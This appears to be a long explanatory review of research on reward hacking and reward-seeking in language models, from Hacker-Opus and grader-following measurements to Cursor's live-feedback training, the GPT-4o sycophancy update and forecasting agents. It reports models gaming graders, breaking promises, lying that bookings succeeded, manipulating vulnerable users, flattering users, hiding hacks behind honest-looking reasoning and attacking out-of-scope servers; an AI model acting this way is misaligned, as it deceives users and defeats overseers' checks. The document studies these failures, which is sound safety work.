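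The agent could only steer a boat, so its bad habit stayed in the game. A language model can do many kinds of work, and its pretraining text usually includes material about tests, graders and AI training. If a flawed grader rewards it for cheating, it may learn a trick that works on one kind of task. It may also learn a more general habit, such as working out what the grader rewards and doing that.

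### A Claude model trained on broken tasks

In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported the results of deliberately training a model on flawed environments. An environment is a task together with its tools and grader. The researchers took a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 from early in its reinforcement learning, trained it on the worst environments they could find, and called the result Hacker-Opus.

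Hacker-Opus cheated on many other graded tasks. It took actions it apparently predicted would score well, even when they were harmful, deceptive or clearly against the wishes of the user or developer. But on tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the regular Opus. It refused to help a user with a terrorist plot and refused to escape onto the open internet when urged to. The researchers could overcome these refusals by telling the model in an added prompt that its work would be graded and putting a clearly visible grader in its environment.

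This is partly reassuring, because ordinary users rarely mention graders. But a safety test that looked like an ordinary conversation would have missed the problem, and many workplaces have some features of a test. For example, the online shop might tell its support agent that managers check its resolution rate every week, and it is hard to predict whether a model like Hacker-Opus would treat that as grading.

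### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Researchers designed Hacker-Opus's training to go wrong. Apollo Research, which studies risks from AI, worked with OpenAI to look for a similar tendency in a model that nobody had deliberately taught to cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The CoastRunners agent collected plenty of reward but wasn't reward-seeking in this sense, because it had no concept of a grader.

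A model that tries to please its users and one that tries to please its grader behave identically when users and grader want the same thing. The researchers therefore had to make the two disagree. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to Python code that builds a list in a single expression, while users prefer code that builds it step by step in a loop. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in how the two copies then write code:

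$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here *f* is one of the two styles, *G* is the grader and *D* is the opposing party. *R*(*G*<sub>f</sub>, *D*<sub>¬f</sub>) is the share of answers in style *f* from the copy whose documents describe a grader that prefers *f* and an opposing party that prefers the alternative. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the opposing party's. An earlier version of the method failed because it described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the other parties shared it.

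A rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move, so the researchers averaged their results in log-odds. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts about as much as a rise from 90% to 96%.

They chose coding styles with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, so that a model would have little reason to prefer one apart from what the documents said. They tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

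The main experiment used four checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training, from an o3 run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those parties against each other, the gap between them changed much less. The late checkpoints had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not to every authority the documents described. The rise was clear on two of the four main evaluations but smaller and less certain on the other two.

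Another test measured honesty instead of coding style. The model could finish its task only by using a tool it had promised a supervisor not to use. The table shows how often two of the checkpoints broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
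| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents in the first column didn't teach it to lie. Most of the gap comes from the second column, where the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. After seeing them, the model nearly always kept its promise, even though, according to the same documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. This conduct is better, but it seems to depend on what the model expects the grader to reward. The researchers found a similar pattern in a task that gave the model a reason to falsify regulatory reports.

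They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap for one of the style choices was 86 percentage points in the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, compared with 33 points in the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so the gpt-oss model, at least, had probably learned something broader than the exploits.

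The evidence of a rise during ordinary training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model might mean that it doesn't seek reward, or only that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

### Why an earlier study found wider misalignment

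In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained models on coding environments from the company's production training. The models that learned to reward hack then misbehaved on unrelated evaluations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in areas the training never covered.

Outsiders have no access to Claude's parameters or Anthropic's environments, so Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Like Anthropic, they told the models about the hacks in advance, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents. When the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to use them in most training runs, even though the prompt also told them not to. When the models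 knew about the hacks only from documents, two of the four learned to use them.

The wider misalignment was much less consistent than the hacking. One of the worst models framed a colleague in 65% of runs on one evaluation but misbehaved in no more than 5.5% of runs on three others. In two of the four models, the documents about hacking raised the overall misalignment score before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had reported no such rise. Some of the misalignment in these two models may therefore have come from the documents rather than from the reward for hacking.

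Hacker-Opus may have turned out differently because its starting point was different. In the document-based version of the 2025 study, the model went from text prediction to training on the documents, then a short warm-up on coding transcripts, then straight into reinforcement learning. Hacker-Opus began as a copy of Opus 4.8, which presumably already had a more settled character as an assistant.

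What a model learns from cheating may also depend on whether the cheating disobeys instructions. If a prompt forbids a hack and the grader rewards it, training reinforces disobedience along with the hack. If a task is broken, an honest solution may be unable to pass, so a model could learn to treat cheating as part of taking tests without becoming less obedient in general.

Some experiments suggest that the prompt affects what a model learns from cheating. Using a technique called inoculation prompting, Anthropic trained a model on examples of hacking in which the prompts asked for the hacks, and the model did not learn to hack. Telling a model that hacking is acceptable in general seems less effective than asking for the hack in the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but the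 documents did not prevent wider misalignment once the model had learned to hack.

Misalignment can also remain after it seems to have gone. Owain Evans, who helped discover emergent misalignment, tested several remedies, including good training data and prompts that gave an innocent explanation for the bad behaviour. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with him, the models then seemed almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the misalignment often returned when a prompt resembled the context in which they had learned it. Hacker-Opus similarly behaved well until a grader appeared, whereas the models in the 2025 study also misbehaved on unrelated evaluations. The two Anthropic studies used different starting models, environments and ways of introducing the hacks, so comparing their results can't show which of these differences mattered most.

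### Reading motives from reasoning text

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and some of that reasoning mentions graders. In one of Højmark and colleagues' tests, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The checkpoint set the request aside in its reasoning and answered with an even number.

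A developer who looked only for statements like this would miss some reward-seeking. On tests designed to bring it out, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, which found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

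A model's output can make it look better than it is. One model reasoned that it should follow users' preferences because graders would reward that. A test that recorded only its final choice would have counted this as loyalty to users. When Golechha and colleagues penalised models for moving far from their starting point during training, the models still learned to hack, but their reasoning often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. These models also showed less misalignment beyond hacking than models trained without the penalty, so openly reasoning about a hack may be associated with broader misalignment.

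Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied what happens when a reward conflicts with principles a model has already learned. They trained gpt-oss-20b on a short constitution whose rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests written in a particular style. After 60 steps of training with this reward, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a model not trained on the constitution. By step 120, the two rates were about the same.

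The constitution had a more lasting effect on the reasoning. Before 92% of its harmful answers, the model trained on the constitution argued that its rules didn't apply, in one case because the object was "just a small weapon". The other model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. Both models ended up giving harmful answers about equally often, so the arguments probably justified the behaviour more than they caused it. In a similar experiment with hackable coding tasks, both kinds of model also learned to cheat, and automatic monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by the models with a constitution.

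In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. METR concluded in an August report that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked. This would fit reward-seeking, but the link to training rewards is still a hypothesis. Khursheed and colleagues say only that rewards for misbehaviour "could be one factor". Hacker-Opus also hacked in a simulation of the incident, but it is a different model with different training.

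Anthropic has had security incidents involving its own models, and its pre-release audits did not warn of misalignment that severe. It has since renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour, and added a test that gives the model a faulty security exercise it can't solve within the rules. These steps suggest that Anthropic considers flawed rewards a plausible cause of the misalignment, but they don't test whether flawed rewards caused it.

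### Reward, shortcut or role?

There are at least three possible explanations for these habits. The model may have learned to seek reward, so it works out what a grader will reward and does that. Like the boat, it may have learned only shortcuts for particular tasks. Or it may have learned a role that the context brings out, acting like an unscrupulous exam candidate when a task resembles its training and like a helpful assistant otherwise.

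A shortcut doesn't depend on any belief about the grader, so it should persist when those beliefs change. In the late o3 checkpoints and the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, new beliefs about the grader changed even the choice between equivalent coding styles, which shortcuts alone can't easily explain. Shortcuts better explain the behavior of the hacking version of Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat but responded only weakly to beliefs about the grader. They may also explain why Khursheed and colleagues' models carried only a little of the hacking they learned on coding tasks over to short writing tasks. On the writing tasks, the models trained on a constitution still hacked less than the original gpt-oss-20b.

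Reward-seeking is harder to distinguish from a learned role, because a visible grader offers a reward and also makes the task look like training. Both explanations fit Hacker-Opus. A better test keeps the setting the same but has the grader reward honesty. A reward-seeking model should then become honest, while a model in a cheating role should keep cheating. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty, which favours reward-seeking for that model. The models that framed a colleague fit the role explanation better, because their training had rewarded them for passing coding tests and formatting their reasoning correctly, not for harming anyone.

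Khursheed and colleagues tried putting the constitution in the model's instructions and, separately, beginning its reasoning with a reminder of the rules. Neither brought the rate of harmful answers close to its level before the training. A reminder might have been enough to bring back the original role if the training had only added a bad role alongside it. Either the bad role was too strong for a reminder to displace, or the training had changed something more basic than the model's choice of role.

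The explanations may also be true of different parts of the same model's behaviour. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that current models try to appear successful across many kinds of task, and that a jumble of separate motivations drives most of this behaviour. Such a model could exaggerate how well it had done a job without thinking about a grader. Changing its beliefs about graders would then leave much of the problem in place, and a test based on those beliefs would underestimate the problem.

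## What happens when the reward comes from users' reactions?

Users react to an agent's work within minutes or hours. They keep or delete a piece of code, say thanks or ask again, and sometimes press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. These reactions cost a company very little and come from people with real tasks. But users usually react before they know how the work turned out, and they react only to the part they can see.

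### Training a coding agent on live use

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, Composer, that edits files and runs commands for programmers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains Composer on its users' reactions. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments, which works well because computers are easy to simulate. The person directing the agent is much harder to simulate, so Cursor also trains on real users' reactions.

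Each training cycle takes about five hours. The editor records what users do after Composer responds, and Cursor's data systems turn billions of tokens (fragments of words) from these interactions into rewards. The training program then uses the rewards to update the model's parameters. Before releasing the new version, Cursor runs it on several test suites, including its own CursorBench, to check for serious losses of ability. If the results are good, users get the new version, and their reactions to it are used in the next cycle.

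The cycle needs large batches because a single reaction is weak evidence about the model. A programmer may delete good code because her plans changed. Suppose users keep 80% of Composer's edits. In a sample of 100 edits, chance typically moves that figure by about four percentage points, enough to hide a small improvement. In a sample of 10,000, chance moves it by only 0.4 points.

Because the cycle is short, users react to the model being trained rather than to an older version. Suppose users complain that Composer writes too many comments in its code, and one update fixes this. Further training on the old complaints could push the model into writing too few. Jackson and colleagues give such overshooting as one reason to avoid stale data.

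Cursor A/B tested Composer 1.5, giving some users the new version and others the old one. It reported that edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%, but it published no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are close to what the training rewards, so they are weak evidence that users were better off in other ways. An agent could improve both by attempting only safe edits, and one of the reward hacks that Cursor found worked in much this way.

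### Cursor's two reward hacks

Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and users accept 90% of Composer's attempts at the easy ones and 20% at the hard ones. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection −1, easy tasks earn 0.8 on average and hard tasks −0.6, for an overall average of 0.1. An attempt at a hard task therefore has an average advantage of −0.7, and each update makes such attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, other actions, including broken calls, become more likely. On easy tasks, ordinary attempts have an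 average advantage of 0.7, so updates make them more likely and broken calls less likely.

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick, but the arithmetic works even if the model has no information that Cursor discards anything. They fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the invented case, a broken call would then have an advantage of about −1.1, lower than that of an honest attempt.

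The other hack was to ask a clarifying question instead of writing code. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so asking let it avoid a penalty for bad code. If an edit has a 30% chance of success and earns 1 for success and −1 for failure, its expected reward is −0.4, while a question earns 0. Asking is often the right choice when a request is ambiguous, and Cursor wanted Composer to do it. But because of a quirk in the reward function, which Jackson and colleagues don't specify, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply.

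Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, since a model can exploit any step between the user's action and the reward. But they argue that cheating is also more likely to be caught, because users with work to do notice when it isn't done, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score. Each hack in live training then serves as a bug report. They say that a higher reward means a better model if "our reward truly captures what users want", and their argument depends on that condition.

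That is true by definition, but the condition wasn't met in either of Cursor's examples. Users may well have found the extra questions annoying, but this didn't reduce the reward for asking them enough to stop the decline in editing. Cursor's staff caught the decline by monitoring the editing rate and changed the reward function themselves. Real users provide evidence that a simulation lacks, but someone has to look for it outside the reward, and it is limited to what users notice. A programmer sees within minutes that her code doesn't run, but she may not discover a security flaw for months.

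Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects future agents to work alone for longer, with users checking in every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer, but Jackson and colleagues expect it to be clearer, because the user would be judging finished work.

### A judge that reads the user's reply

Few users press a rating button, so a system that learns from ordinary conversation has to judge the agent's last action from the user's reply. Cursor doesn't explain how it identifies messages that express dissatisfaction. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in full, including the instructions to the model that interprets the replies. The system trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that works on a user's own computer.

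After each action, a judge model reads the agent's output and what came next, such as the user's reply or a tool result. It votes 1 if the action seems to have succeeded, −1 if it seems to have failed and 0 if the evidence is unclear. The system can take several votes and use the majority. Since a live request gets only one response, the vote serves as the advantage.

The reaction comes from outside the training system, but the reward again comes from a grader. The grader is instructed to treat any request for a change as negative feedback, never as a new instruction. A user who likes a first draft and asks for a shorter version would lower the draft's score. A tool result without an error counts as a success, so an agent that deleted the wrong file without triggering an error could earn a 1. The grader receives the agent's output and the next event but not the user's original request, which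 makes such mistakes hard to catch. If a user thanks the agent for a false statement, the grader has no independent way to check the statement.

Some replies also explain what the agent should have done, such as "you should have checked the file first". A single number would lose that information, so the judge condenses the reply into a short hint. The system then adds the hint to the original request and asks how likely the same model would have been to write each token of its response. In the simplest version, the advantage of a token *y* is

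$$A(y) = \log \pi(y \mid \text{request},\, \text{hint}) - \log \pi(y \mid \text{request})$$

The advantage is positive for tokens that the hint makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. The main version makes this comparison for the model's four most likely tokens at each position. It also caps the differences, because a few extreme values can destabilise training.

Wang and colleagues tested the system by having another language model play the users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the agent's first reply met the user's preference three times in a row.

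When the three users shared one model, training on votes and hints together took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for votes alone and 29.7 for hints alone. Mem0, a system that stores notes about the user and leaves the model unchanged, took 14.5. When each user had a separate model, the combined training took 15.0 sessions and Mem0 took 15.1. Combined training therefore had an advantage over keeping notes only when the users shared a model.

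The preferences were also easy to satisfy with superficial features. The teaching assistant's main criterion was a response of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher's was warm phrases such as "well done!" Before training, one comment on a pupil's work gave only the correct answer, 189 hours. After training, it was several paragraphs of praise with emojis and the words "Brilliant work!" The simulated teacher would presumably approve, but the experiment didn't measure whether such comments help pupils learn.

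Wang and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems using tools. Adding a judge's score for each step to the reward for a correct answer raised the model's final score from 0.19 to 0.25. They warn that live users could poison a model with misleading corrections or malicious instructions, and that a personalised model may store private information.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

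OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI didn't publish its weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how a moderate change in weights can change which reply earns more reward. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings average 0.5 for the frank reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. If ratings make up a quarter of the total reward, the frank reply earns more, 0.725 to 0.675. If they make up half, the flattering reply earns more, 0.75 to 0.65. The switch happens when the ratings' share passes one third.

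The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI had seen memory of past conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI reported no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so the signal's share of the effect is unknown.

The checks before release failed partly because they relied on similar evidence. OpenAI ran A/B tests with a small number of users, measuring thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those that could block a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users.

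OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

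The episode gives some support to Cursor's claim that real use exposes bad behaviour. OpenAI noticed the problem within about two days of the full release, although its pre-release tests with real users had missed it. But users' ratings had contributed to the problem, and OpenAI had to interpret other signs to find it. OpenAI now says it will block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all.

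### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had produced a more extreme version of this problem in 2024. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already gone through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the tests. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft when users wanted approval for them.

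In one task, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool always returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to rate the model badly if it mentioned one. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all. The users were right to be annoyed that they had no ticket, but by giving honest reports of the failure low ratings, they trained the model to lie. Cursor's claim is weakest in this situation because the user finds out about the failure only after giving the reward.

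Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and manipulated them while treating everyone else properly. This still happened when the descriptions didn't call these users gullible.

A company could easily miss such behaviour if it looked only at average approval. If manipulation raises the approval of 2% of users from 0.3 to 0.9, the average rises by only 0.012. But training acts on individual conversations, and in conversations with those users the difference is 0.6. The model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also barely changed, presumably because those tests rarely resembled conversations with the vulnerable users.

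The researchers tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the trained model switched from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded to steering users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. Mixing in ordinary safety data didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

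The experiment shows that a model trained with a simple method can learn to find a small group of exploitable users if their ratings reward it for doing so. It can't show how often live training would produce manipulation, because all the users were simulated and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour in certain cases. The researchers also describe one of their four tasks, in which users who take harmful advice go on to have a good experience, as unrealistic.

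### Persuading evaluators of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, although these were paid evaluators, not users. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training against a learned reward model. Wen and colleagues trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. For the questions, they tried one reward model trained on evaluations of similar answers and another trained on general preferences. For the programs, a solution earned the reward if it passed the problem's two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests.

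They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
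|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the outputs after training, but correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance at judging the answers. The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote, though training had used different tests.

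Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators hadn't simply stopped trying. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for correctness, it became more accurate, and its mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward caused most of the problem.

The models were small even for 2024, and evaluators with more time or skill might have caught more errors. But most users also have limited time, and nobody pays them extra for spotting a mistake. Unlike the evaluators, users often find out later whether an answer was right, and their ratings would be more accurate if they gave them then.

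### Showing evaluators the consequences first

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested a way to get these later judgments without waiting. In its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what happens after a user follows an assistant's advice. The evaluator sees this simulated result before giving feedback.

Suppose a shopper wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Before she buys, her satisfaction depends on what she expects to receive, and the assistant can raise it by giving her false expectations. Liang and colleagues express the difference between judging before and after the result as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

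$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

Here *z* is the shopper's state of mind after the conversation, *s* is the actual state of the world, including the television's resolution, and *U* is the benefit she can expect from acting on what she believes. The foresight value uses her own beliefs *b* about the television, which the assistant can influence. The hindsight value uses a separate model of the world, *P*<sub>W</sub>, which the assistant's claims don't affect. A false claim may still change what she buys, but it can't improve the simulated television.

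The researchers trained assistants based on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to give advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. The user chose from three options or chose nothing, and only the assistant could see a table of the options' features. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, simulated the results and gave the feedback. The researchers also measured the user's true benefit. Choosing nothing scored 0, an option that didn't meet the user's requirement scored −1, and a suitable option scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. For example, if two suitable 8K televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores about 0.77.

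In the shopping task, Llama-2-7B trained on immediate feedback had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true benefit of −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training with simulated hindsight lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised the true benefit to 0.18. A company that compared the two assistants by immediate ratings would have chosen the one that misled its customers. When the small assistant model also simulated the results, the true benefit was still 0.12, so the method didn't need a very accurate simulator in this simple setting.

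Liang and colleagues also tested two shopping assistants on 200 people. Each participant received a product requirement, asked an assistant about the options and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 right after deciding. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the item, which the researchers counted as regret.

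| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The assistants' first ratings were almost the same, although one assistant was much worse. But nobody spent their own money or lived with the product, and the study covered only ten shopping scenarios. The researchers compared their simulated feedback with people's judgments in another ten scenarios. It matched the majority's preference between assistants every time, which is encouraging, but the test was too small to support strong conclusions about more complicated choices.

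The method also left some room for deception. In most of the experiments, the evaluator saw information only about the product the user had bought. In one example, a shopper needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models qualified, at $770 and $950. The assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model qualified, and the shopper bought it. The simulated result confirmed that it had adjustable racks, so the evaluator could not tell that the assistant's claim about the cheaper model was false. Showing the evaluator the other options as well would expose this deception.

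A simulator can also make the same mistake repeatedly. The assistant can't use persuasion to get a more favourable prediction, but training can still favour recommendations whose outcomes the simulator overestimates. The developer can prevent this kind of error about a television's resolution by giving the simulator the correct specifications. Whether an online course leads to a job is much harder to simulate, because it depends on the student, the employers and what happens over the following months.

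## How are agents trained on outcomes that arrive days or weeks later, and what do they learn?

A developer can wait and record the results of an agent's work instead of simulating them. How useful that record is for training depends on whether the agent influences the outcome. Suppose the online shop wants to know which customers will still be buying from it in a year. A forecasting agent could estimate this from order histories without contacting any customers, whereas the support agent's replies influence who keeps buying.

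A forecast doesn't change the event unless somebody acts on it, so the developer can collect many forecasts of one event and score them all against the same result. Past events work too, provided the policy can't find out how they ended. The developer can do neither with the support agent, because each customer receives only one reply.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting agents usually give a probability, and the most common way to score it is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the result *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower Brier score is better, so the reward is its negative:

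$$R = -(p - y)^2$$

Suppose an agent gives a 70% chance that a court will block a merger. The Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the court blocks it and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is *q*, the average score over many such events is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The second term is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance, so an agent gets the best (lowest) average score by reporting that chance honestly. If the true chance is 70%, an agent that says 70% averages 0.21, one that says 90% averages 0.25, and one that says 100% averages 0.30.

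An agent that always predicts 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 on any set of questions. If only one in five of the events happens, an agent that always predicts 20% gets a better score, 0.16, without using any information about the individual events. Part of an improvement in the Brier score can therefore come from learning how often events in the question set happen.

Some researchers instead use the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the actual result. It also rewards honesty, but it penalizes misplaced certainty much more than the Brier score does. An agent that gives a 0.1% probability to an event that then happens loses 6.9 points under the log score, while the most it can lose under the Brier score is 1.

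Expected calibration error is a separate measure of how closely forecast probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Researchers sort the forecasts into bins, usually ten, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of the predicted events that happened. An error of 0.20 means the two differed by 20 percentage points on average.

### Waiting for the event

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on questions about events that had not yet happened. Every day, its software collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. A language model removes questions that are unimportant, unsafe to publish or impossible to settle objectively. About 2,000 remain on a typical day, and the software keeps 500, spread across different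 subjects.

At 20:00 the agent researches each question with at least one web search and gives a probability. It makes four attempts at every question, and the system stores each rollout without a reward. At 20:30 the next day, programs written for the individual websites look up the results. The system fills in the rewards, and GRPO updates the policy. The update excludes text returned by the search engine, because the policy didn't write it.

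The researchers trained three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days, saved a copy of each model after each day, and later tested all the copies on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose with each day of training, while the Brier score and calibration error fell, and most subject areas improved. The trained agents also beat their untrained versions on a separate benchmark that includes multiple-choice and numerical questions. They sometimes beat GPT-5.4 with web search, but that benchmark has at most 50 questions a day and the comparison covered only five days.

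All the training questions were due to resolve within about a day, but many results didn't arrive on time. Over five days, an average of 35.65% of questions had no retrievable answer when the system checked. Some websites published late, and some events were postponed or cancelled. Han and colleagues discarded those questions, which left about 320 of the 500. This wastes rollouts and may also distort training, since the policy learns only from events that happen on schedule.

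The experiment shows that a training system can store rollouts and reward them a day later without losing the benefit. It doesn't include a comparison with the same models trained on past events, so it can't show how much training on live questions helped.

### Training on events that have already happened

A language model's training text ends at some date. Researchers can treat events that happened after that date as future outcomes, without waiting, if they control what the model reads.

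In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a betting site where the price of a bet on an event serves as a probability. For each question, they picked a random date from the period when betting was open and gave the model only news headlines from before that date. The model saw every question once, in chronological order, because repeated passes let it memorise the results. A later run added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

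Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used only generated questions. Their software froze a news archive at a given date and wrote questions about what might happen next. A separate language model with access to later news then determined the outcomes. They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 such questions about events days to several weeks away, using the log score as the reward.

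The table compares the models before and after training. The scores are comparable only within each set of questions, because some sets are harder than others.

| Test questions | Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 from Polymarket | 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| | After training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| | OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
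| | Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| 293 from Metaculus, a forecasting site | Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
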